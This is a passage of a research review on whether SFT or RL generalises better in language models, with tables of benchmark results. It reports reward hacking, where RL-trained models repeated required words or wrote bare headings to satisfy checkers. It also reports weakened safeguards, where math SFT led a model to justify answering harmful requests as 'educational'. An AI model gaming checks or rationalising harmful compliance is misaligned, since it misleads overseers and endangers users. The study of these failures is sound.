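RL improved every score. SFT with long chains of thought improved mathematics scores nearly as much but lowered six of the eight other scores. On the four non-mathematical reasoning tests, the RL scores average 51.0 (the paper gives this average as 60.0), compared with 45.3 for this SFT model and 30.2 for the base model.

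Planning accounts for nearly all of SFT's gain on those four tests. On the other three, the base model averages 36.6, the SFT model trained on long chains of thought 37.5 and the RL model 46.2. The jump in planning also distorts the transfer index, so the individual scores are a better guide. The SFT model trained on shorter solutions has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, far above RL's 79.6, because its planning score rose from a very low start and its mathematics score hardly improved.

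One of the examples suggests that SFT on mathematics can harm answers to ordinary requests by teaching the model to deliberate at length, even over a short email. The prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. Huan and colleagues counted the tokens in each answer that the trained model ranked differently from the base model. The RL model's answer had 14 and the SFT model's had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several instances of "Wait".

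### Scores that fall before they rise

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* argues that many such comparisons stop SFT too early. The researchers trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions, again written by Qwen3-32B and checked for correctness. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics, but its score for following precise instructions had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%. With a lower learning rate, that score fell to 40.5%, close to the SFT results of Huan and colleagues.

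The researchers then trained for eight passes. In the main run, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 37.5% to 55.1%. The next table shows averages over three runs with different random seeds and uses the paper's other science score for the base model, 41.8%.

| Passes through the data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Precise instructions | Average length of science answers (tokens) |
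|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 1 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 8 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

Answer length helps explain the dip. After a quarter of a pass, answers to the precise-instruction prompts averaged 28,300 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, so the model must often have reached the limit before it finished. It seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to use the extra text or to stop. Later answers were shorter and more accurate.

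Repetition mattered more than the number of problems. With the same batch size and number of updates, the model scored 59.9% in science after eight passes over about 2,500 problems, compared with 46.8% after one pass over all 20,480. Eight passes over the full set raised the score to 63.3% but took eight times as much training. More variety in the problems therefore helped, but only once the model had seen the solutions often enough to learn from them.

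The researchers also trained the same base model with GRPO, an RL method, on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. The next table compares the gains from both studies, using the better of the two GRPO runs in mathematics.

| Gain over the base model, in points | Huan and colleagues: SFT | Huan and colleagues: RL | *Rethinking Generalization*: SFT | *Rethinking Generalization*: RL |
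|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +39.0 | +42.7 | +51.3 | +5.0 |
| Programming | −7.8 | +10.9 | +17.6 | +6.5 |
| Science | +13.3 | +15.1 | +19.2 | +7.1 |
| Precise instructions | −26.9 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +1.7 |

The later study's RL run is a poor test of how well successful RL carries over, because the model barely improved at competition mathematics. In the earlier study, Huan and colleagues gained 42.7 points on it with RL from the same base model. The later study's researchers also warn that they did not match total computation and that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. If we set the weak runs aside and compare the later study's SFT with the earlier study's RL, SFT has the larger gain in every row. This comparison is rough because the two studies tested their models differently (the same base model scored 60.4% on one mathematics test in the first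 study and 77.8% in the second), but it shows that SFT on mathematics need not damage performance in other subjects.

### What the solutions contain

How well SFT generalised to other subjects also depended on the solutions in the training data. The researchers compared several datasets of 20,480 examples by training Qwen3-14B-Base on each for eight passes.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Precise instructions |
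|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the chains of thought | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| The same problems, short solutions by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Programming, long chains of thought | 95.7% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 73.7% |

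Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* attributes this to their poor quality, since many skip steps. But the other mathematics solutions came from a model in the same family as the one being trained, so they were probably much closer to its own writing. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of who wrote the solutions.

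Countdown is an arithmetic game where players combine a few numbers to reach a target. Its solutions contain almost no mathematical knowledge, only trial and error, checking and backtracking. Yet training on them raised the science score by nearly 9 points, and it improved mathematics more than training on real mathematics problems without the chains of thought. The model seems to learn a way of working through problems that carries over to other subjects. Training on programming data also supports this, since it raised the AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 60.3%.

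The model followed precise instructions better, however, without the long chains of thought, and training on Countdown lowered its score. The same mathematics training with long solutions also lowered the instruction-following score from 55.2% to 42.3% in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and from 51.1% to 46.9% in InternLM2.5-20B, although both models gained about 20 points in science.

A model also has to be capable enough to make use of the solutions. After eight passes on the long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from 58.9% to 56.2% in mathematics and from 14.3% to 9.4% in science. Its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens, and on a number theory problem it repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the output limit. Capability also depends on more than size. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started with weaker mathematics, and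 training on Countdown raised its mathematics score by less than one point.

We would expect this pattern if the examples mainly select a way of answering. A capable base model may already be able to reason carefully about science, so training on about 20,000 solved arithmetic games can make it more likely to do so. A weaker model has fewer ways of answering to select from and copies surface features of the text.

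### More answers to harmful requests

The same training weakened the model's refusals. GPT-4.1 judged the model's answers to 300 harmful requests. The share of requests it fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7% after SFT on mathematics with long chains of thought. Training on the same solutions without the chains of thought raised the share only to 23.3%, so the mathematics itself was not the main cause.

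Some of the answers suggest how this happens. The base model often refused in a sentence, whereas the trained model would start with a warning, reason that the request might be "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details with caveats. Text-matching rules found this kind of self-justification in 6.3% of the base model's answers and 67.3% of the trained model's. Part of that rise may come from length, since longer answers have more chances to match the rules.

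*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* suggests that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and treated its own reluctance as another obstacle. If so, the same persistence that helps with science questions also causes the harm. The comparison with GRPO did not include this test, so it doesn't show whether RL on mathematics has the same effect.

### Right answers in the wrong form

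Lost knowledge cannot explain some of the largest drops in score after SFT. The test of spotting invented facts requires a "Yes" or "No" answer, so guessing would score about 50%, but the SFT models of Huan and colleagues scored 2.3% and 3.3%. In the later study, similar training raised the same base model's score from 54.7% to 72.8%. The very low scores probably mean that the grader could not find a yes or no where it expected one.

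The same problem affects the general tests in the study by Hou and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other tasks. One of these, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score around 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B lowered this to 1.1%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* gives 34.8% for the same base model on the same test.

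The difference probably comes from the prompts. Hou and colleagues asked for a boxed final answer in training, as is usual in mathematics, but used their testing software's standard format for MMLU-Pro. The other study asked for a boxed answer on MMLU-Pro. In Hou and colleagues' test, a model that always boxes its answer could choose the right option and still get no credit. The RL model was trained with the same boxed format but scored 45.7%, so it adapted to the test much better. This resembles Lin and colleagues' result, in which SFT on a fixed instruction led models to ignore a changed one.

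To see how much this matters, we can leave out MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+, where the scores show the same pattern.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average of 12 general tasks | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, one answer per problem, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
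| SFT, one answer per problem, 70% RL-trained model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |

RL's lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2 over the best of these SFT models, and from 8.9 points to 3.0 over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Most of the apparent gap in general reasoning therefore comes from two closely related tests, where many scores seem to have depended on the form of the answer.

RL's 10-point gain should be treated with the same caution, because almost 90% of it comes from four tasks: the two MMLU-Pro tests, a planning test and a collection of difficult puzzles called BIG-Bench Hard. The base model scored only 10.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so it may have had trouble with that format as well. On the other eight tasks, the average rose from 42.6 to 44.3. Learning to finish an answer properly helps users, but it is a much smaller achievement than learning to reason about new subjects.

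### As many answers as RL

Hou and colleagues also trained SFT models on more answers per problem. With as many correct answers as RL had produced, SFT performed almost as well as RL. Adding as many wrong answers closed the gap, but only when most of the answers came from the RL-trained model.

| Source of about 138,000 SFT answers | Average of 12 general tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
| 50% RL-trained model, 50% Qwen3-14B | 42.9 |
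| RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |
| (RL itself) | 43.8 |

Training on the full number of answers per problem instead of one added 5.0 points when the RL-trained model wrote the answers but only 1.8 when Qwen3-14B wrote them, so the larger gain did not come from more data alone. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the larger datasets, so we can't tell whether the extra answers improved the model's reasoning or helped it answer MMLU-Pro in the right format.

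The best mixture beat RL by 0.6 points, but the standard error of each score is about 0.4, each method had only one training run, and Hou and colleagues found the best mixture by comparing scores on the tests. With Qwen3-8B-Base, an even mixture did best, scoring 42.6 to RL's 42.5. These results are much stronger evidence that SFT can match RL than that it can beat it.

The wrong answers did no harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct ones, the average hardly changed (43.4 compared with 43.7). Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of the wrong answers. A solution with a mistake near the end can still be a useful example for most of its length.

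With about the same amount of training, using fewer distinct answers and repeating them more gave lower scores on the general tasks. Repetition helped in the Qwen3-14B experiment, but that model was learning to write very long solutions from another model's examples, and its early scores suggest that one pass was too few to learn their form. A model copying its own RL-trained version may have less to learn about form and more to gain from new content.

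### Do rare methods explain the benefit?

Hou and colleagues propose that more answers per problem help because they include more ways of solving it. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, and it identified 138, such as the pigeonhole principle and generating functions. A few were very common and many were rare. The dataset with eight answers per problem from the RL-trained model covered 132 methods, compared with 101 for the dataset with one answer per problem.

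A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, which favours larger datasets. A method used in 0.2% of answers appears about 30 times among 15,000 answers and 276 times among 138,000, so it counts as covered only in the larger dataset, even if the mix of methods is identical.

A more direct test removed the rare methods from the training data. The resulting model used them 455 times on MMLU-Pro, down from 550, and the uses that led to a correct answer fell from 108 to 40. Because the model still used the methods hundreds of times without those examples, most of that ability must have come from pretraining. Correct uses fell proportionally more than total uses, but the form of the answer matters a lot on this test. Rare methods may help, but these counts don't show that they are why SFT caught up.

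Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a very simple network. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each method, and the SFT data contains one common method and many rare ones. On new problems that only one method can solve, SFT succeeds if that method makes up at least $1/\ln K$ of the training answers. If its share is at most $1/K$, SFT gives the right answer no more than half the time. RL succeeds on these problems whichever method they require. For $K=100$, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

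RL's success in this proof depends on the network initially giving all the correct answers to a question nearly equal probability, which a single large RL update preserves. Real models usually give some methods higher probability from the start. In the three-answer example, B began with three times the probability of C, and RL without a KL penalty widened that gap. The proof explains why SFT can neglect rare methods, but it doesn't establish that RL preserves them in a language model.

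### Leaving out the hardest examples

A model trained with GRPO learns mostly from prompts it sometimes solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* tests whether this selection of prompts could explain RL's advantage over SFT, using models that accept images and text.

The researchers sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B for each training example and sorted the examples into easy (all correct), medium (some correct) and hard (none correct). They ran SFT on equal numbers of each. Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of object by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions by 14.1. Training on medium examples raised accuracy on the new photographs by 7.3 points and on the artistic versions by 1.4.

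They next compared training methods on the full dataset. The tests below use artistic images, unusually difficult photographs, and two sets of descriptions that the model must match to the right object in a picture.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy on the four unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.1% |
| SFT on all examples | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 60.4% |
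| SFT on easy and medium examples | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last row, but the four scores average 61.1%.) Removing the hard examples was enough to raise SFT from below the starting model to slightly above RL. When hard examples made up only 5% of the data, accuracy on artistic images was 3.7 points lower than with none. Hard examples also produced much larger gradients, as we would expect, since the SFT loss produces larger gradients for tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

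The advantage over RL may depend on which weights the researchers trained. Most of their experiments changed only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights of a smaller model, accuracy on artistic images was 50.6% after GRPO, 45.0% after SFT on medium examples and 35.0% after ordinary SFT. Filtering improved SFT in both settings, but filtered SFT did not always match RL.

Hou and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where SFT on the roughly 10,000 problems that RL had solved at least once carried over to other subjects better than SFT on about 15,000 problems that included harder ones. A developer can apply this filter without running RL, by sampling a few answers from the starting model. But the model then doesn't learn from the examples it most needs help with. On new photographs of familiar objects, ordinary SFT still had the highest accuracy, at 93.7%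 compared with 91.4% for SFT on easy and medium examples.

### When RL writes the demonstrations

The SFT results that rival RL also all relied on answers from models trained with RL. Hou and colleagues' best dataset took 90% of its answers from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the long mathematics solutions, had also been trained partly with RL, and replacing it with DeepSeek R1, which was also RL-trained, gave similar results. Lin and colleagues' chains of thought came from an RL-trained model too.

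These results are still evidence that the SFT loss can teach more than narrow habits, because a model trained to imitate RL-made answers gained almost everything that RL itself provides. But they do not show that SFT could have replaced RL, because RL helped to produce the behaviour that SFT copied. Copying an RL-trained model makes most sense when that model can supply demonstrations for many others.

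RL-made answers might help because they contain better reasoning, or simply because they are close to what the model being trained would write anyway. Hou and colleagues did not compare them with correct answers from the original model, which would also be close to the model's own writing but would lack any reasoning gains from RL. In the programming experiment with 64 training problems, SFT on the original model's own correct answers matched RL on unrelated problems, so closeness may be enough in some cases. On Chaudhry's number problems, however, SFT on the model's own answers remained well behind RL, which suggests that closeness was not enough.

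Examples written by a reasoning model can also teach more than their subject. Qwen3-32B can already answer questions about science and programming, and its solutions to Countdown puzzles show how it checks its work and changes course. A student model that improves at science after training on these solutions has generalised from arithmetic, but the solutions also showed it a general method that Qwen3-32B had already learned. Detailed solutions written by people, with the false starts left in, would better test what SFT can do without RL. The human-written solutions in these experiments were short and often incomplete, so their poor results do not settle the question.

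## Open-ended requests from users

Much of what people ask an assistant has no single correct answer. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort prompts from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% asked for new text, such as a short story, and another 11.2% asked for ideas. Such answers can't be checked automatically, so people or a judge model have to compare them, both to supply the reward and to test the trained model. On these requests, RL has usually done better than SFT alone. But few studies have compared the two, the best known are several years old, and the RL models often had more human feedback to learn from.

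### InstructGPT

The 2022 tests used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model. This SFT model did better than GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples. Contractors preferred the answers of the RL model of the same size to those of the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. They also preferred an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

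The comparison that produced the 73.4% favoured RL, which started from the SFT model, used contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and took about 12 times as much computing as SFT. The result shows that RL improved the SFT model a lot, but more demonstrations might have improved it too.

After one pass through the demonstrations, the SFT model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, but further passes still improved the contractors' ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes. A model can evidently become better at answering requests even as its predictions of another writer's exact words get worse.

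The choice of prompts also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two earlier collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, which had learned from about 13,000 prompts, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up about 18% of customers' requests.

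InstructGPT's training also generalised to the preferences of new people. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the contractors who had produced that data did. In a separate test, reward models trained on the choices of four groups of contractors predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for those four groups.

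InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of the training data was in English. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The selection account predicts this, because the base model could already write French and only needed to treat the prompt as a request. But Ouyang and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, did not measure how often this happened, and noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English. They showed the behaviour only in the RL model, so it could have come from SFT, RL or both.

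Other habits carried over less helpfully. InstructGPT offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few prompts with false premises. InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The contractors had instructions to reward humility, so the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

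### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested how the methods compare as prompts become less like the training data. It studied versions of LLaMA 7B after SFT and after RL from human feedback (RL with a reward model). It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Because this method uses the reward model without RL, it helps show whether an improvement comes from the reward model or from RL.

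One task was to summarise Reddit posts, with news articles as the unfamiliar test. The other was to follow general instructions, with two unfamiliar tests: AlpacaEval, which collects instructions from other datasets, and Sequential Instructions, whose prompts have several steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

RL beat SFT on every test, familiar or new, but it started ahead, so it could have won on new prompts without generalising better. On news articles and AlpacaEval, both methods' win rates fell by similar amounts. On Sequential Instructions, the hardest test, RL's win rate fell much less than SFT's. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, the RL model's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on familiar instructions, as was best-of-16's.

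A small check with human raters makes the news result less certain. GPT-4 preferred the RL model's summary to the reference for six of 25 articles (24%) and the SFT model's for two (8%), while human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. On 25 Reddit posts, human raters favoured RL by 48% to 40%, while GPT-4 scored the models equally. The samples are too small to overturn the main results, but they give little support to the claim that people would notice RL's advantage on news.

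The reward model generalised well from Reddit to news. It predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time for Reddit summaries and 71.6% for news summaries, and people also agreed with each other about 4 points less often on news. Best-of-16's performance fell as much on news as SFT's did. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the drop came from the SFT model's writing, since the drop would have been larger if the reward model had also become worse at judging summaries.

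Later comparisons have not settled whether this advantage holds for open-ended requests. Lin and colleagues found that SFT could match RL on puzzles, and Hou and colleagues found the same for reasoning, but neither study tested the kind of request that Kirk and colleagues used. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a result that favours RL, from training Llama-3.1-8B on one task of predicting its own behaviour and testing it on a wider set. The model scored lower than before training under all three recipes that included SFT, and higher under all three that used only RL. This result concerns transfer between related prediction tasks, so it is weak evidence about requests for letters or stories.

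### Less varied answers

RL made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and in meaning. The RL model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's on both measures, though a third measure, based on contradictions between sentences, showed no real difference. RL also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the models' answers to general instructions, but their measures suit short texts and these answers were longer.

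Part of the reason may be that a reward model rarely scores two answers exactly the same. In the three-answer example, B and C earned the same reward, so RL with a KL penalty kept their original ratio. With a reward model, the ideal policy changes the ratio between any two answers by

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

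Kirk and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is then multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A difference of 0.5 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000, so a slight preference can become a near certainty.

The formula also implies that a strong enough penalty would bring back the SFT model's variety. But Kirk and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ lowered both quality and variety, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation.

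Less variety is a problem for a user who asks for ten ideas, though it matters little to one who wants a single summary. The loss may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes adding a novelty bonus to the reward. On Reddit summaries, this raised average variety by about 18% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% in a 3-billion-parameter model. On general instructions, the trained models' wording was more varied than that of models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone.

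### Why a second-hand reward can help

Training an assistant with a reward model tends to work better than training it directly on the human preferences the reward model learned from. This is puzzling, because a reward model cannot contain more information about what people want than the data it came from, and scoring new answers with it doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain why the indirect route tends to work better.

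They start by showing that the two routes should, in theory, end in the same place. A reward model usually turns scores into predicted preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If people prefer B to C 75% of the time, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln 3$. RL with a bonus for keeping answers varied then makes each answer's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so B becomes three times as likely as C. The direct route replaces the score $r(x,y)$ in the formula with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ and fits the model itself to the preferences, which also makes B three times as likely as C. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same result whenever the reward models and the assistants can represent the same set of functions and training finds the best fit exactly. A similar result holds with a KL penalty.

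They tested this in practice by training small Pythia models, an open family from EleutherAI, to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. Offline DPO trained on the original pairs of summaries. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed a new pair. The reward model was trained on the same human preferences as offline DPO.

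Starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model and trained for the same number of updates, offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries and online DPO won 56.1%. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised its win rate by only half a percentage point, so more prompts do not explain the gain.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. For example, it is easier to tell whether a limerick rhymes than to write one that does. A simple judge takes fewer examples to learn, and neural networks tend to find simple functions first. On this account, the reward model adds no information but narrows the search, because RL returns only writers that are best according to some simple judge. This leaves far fewer candidates than all possible writers. In the earlier bound for $K$ possible models, the number of examples needed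 for a given guarantee grows roughly with $\ln K$, so cutting the candidates from $2^{1000}$ to $2^{100}$ would cut the examples needed by about a factor of ten.

A reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one that matched the summarising model's size. Making the reward model larger than the summarising model brought no clear benefit, so judging summaries seems to need less capacity than writing them.

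### Removing the gap between judging and writing

If this account is right, the benefit of the indirect route should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need little planning, so writing is about as easy as judging.

Judging was harder in the second test. It scored each summary by ROUGE-L, which measures how many of the summary's words appear in the same order in a reference summary withheld from the model. An exact judge would need every reference summary, and any system that had them could copy them.

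| Test | Model size | Offline DPO | Online DPO, continued from the offline model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary summaries (win rate) | 2.8 billion | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Two-word summaries (win rate) | 1.4 billion | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 1.4 billion | 0.354 | 0.352 |

Online DPO raised the smaller model's win rate by 9.6 points on ordinary summaries but by only 1.3 on two-word ones, and did not improve its ROUGE-L score. The model trained on its own new answers in every case, so on-policy data alone was not enough to produce a gain.

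However, both results have other possible explanations. In a two-word summary, one mistake can lead to almost no others, so the theory of compounding errors also predicts a smaller benefit. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot see the reference summaries may judge summaries poorly, and a poor reward would not help, whatever the reason RL usually does. The experiments also compare two ways of learning from preferences, rather than SFT with RL. Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to apply to SFT. Kirk and colleagues' finding that the judge coped with news better than the writer did is consistent with this, but does not test it directly.

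### New constraints on the answer

Some open-ended requests include a constraint that a program can check. For example, a user might ask for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. The recipe has no single correct form, but a program can easily find a repeated word. Researchers can use such constraints to test whether training on some instructions carries over to others.

A model trained by SFT can often follow the constraints in a prompt, but not reliably. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two such models did over 20% better on IFEval, the standard test of this ability, when they had 64 attempts at each prompt instead of one. Repeated attempts therefore give RL correct answers to reinforce.

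The IFEval test has only 25 kinds of constraint, and even some models with 2 billion parameters score 80% or more. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 other kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench because much of their apparent skill was specific to the familiar constraints.

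Pyatkin and colleagues then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Training therefore helped the model follow constraints it had not been trained on, though it still failed on more than half of them.

The variety of the training constraints affected how well models generalised, much as the variety of instructions did for SFT. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFBench uses at most two. Pyatkin and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the numbers in the constraints. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a different range consistently did worse than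 models trained on the test range, but models trained on a wider range that included the test range did as well or better. This is the RL counterpart of Lin and colleagues' result with unfamiliar card values.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts. The DPO pairs came from five other models, and in each pair one answer met every constraint and the other did not.

| Starting model | Method | IFEval (familiar constraints) | IFBench (new constraints) |
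|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| After SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher on familiar constraints but only 1 to 3 points higher on new ones. IFBench has 300 prompts, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. In this comparison, most of RL's advantage did not carry over to new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues did not run SFT on the same prompts, so this experiment does not establish how SFT would have compared.

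### Passing the check and ignoring the request

A program that checks only whether an answer meets a constraint, such as including certain words, gives full marks to an answer that does nothing else. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit and required the answer to include certain words. The trained model repeated those words over and over and never solved the problem.

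The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a general test, also fell, from 33.5 to 21.3, although its scores in mathematics and general knowledge changed little. Pyatkin and colleagues tried using a reward model to adjust the training reward. An answer that met a constraint gained an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6 but removed much of the gain on new constraints, with an IFBench score of only 30%, compared with 44.6% without the reward model.

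In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the 29 training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the typical answer to a held-out prompt had shrunk from 114 words to about 28. Some answers consisted only of the words the constraint required. By step 390, the typical answer was 18 words long, and some answers were just section headings with no text under them.

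Goldstein and colleagues designed a different set of training tasks, LIFT-Train, to prevent this. In each task, the model must write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and meet constraints on particular sections. For example, one section might have to be in German and explain how a tournament began. A judge model checks the content and programs check most of the form, so a document that meets the formal constraints but has no useful content gets very little reward. The next table compares GRPO training on the two sets. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests with more varied, human-written instructions.

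| Test | Before RL | After RL on IFTrain | After RL on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Training on LIFT-Train did not cause the collapse into short answers, and neither did training on a version without outlines, whose prompts looked more like IFTrain's. But neither training set improved scores on the outside tests by more than one point. A 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench, which comes from the same generator as LIFT-Train, came with a gain of less than one point on human-written instructions. RL, like SFT, can fit a model to one style of request, and a better reward does not by itself make what the model learns generalise more widely.

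Training did carry over between more closely related tasks. When Goldstein and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B only on tasks with outlines, its score on tasks without them rose from 60.4% to 80.5%. Training on both kinds raised it to 89.6%. As with SFT, models did best on a kind of request when training included it.

Much stronger models still make mistakes on some of these requests. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on LIFT-Bench when each constraint applied to one section, but 71% when the constraints applied to the whole answer, even though the whole-answer prompts contained far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 averaged 88% and 65%, respectively. These scores do not separate the stages of each model's training, so they cannot show whether SFT or RL is responsible.

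### Evidence from real use

There is little public evidence from real user traffic. The 2026 comparisons of SFT and RL described so far use mathematics, programming, puzzles or other prompts chosen by researchers, and none studies people sending their own requests to a live assistant. IFBench comes closer because it takes its requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. But Pyatkin and colleagues added the constraints themselves and acknowledge that some may seem contrived. The topics in LIFT-Bench come from a list of Wikipedia articles.

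InstructGPT's customers are still the closest example of users making open-ended requests, but they were not typical users. Most had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI's employees and favoured their contacts. Their prompts came from a web page for trying out models, not from finished products. Many were written for an earlier InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, so people may already have been asking for things that this training had taught the model to do. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 instead, and found similar results.

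The contractors who judged the answers had not written the prompts either, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one by SFT and one by RL, assign users to them at random, and ask those users to rate the answers to their own requests. The test would need to run long enough to include requests unlike those in the training data, because an average over familiar requests could hide failures on rare ones.

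## Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

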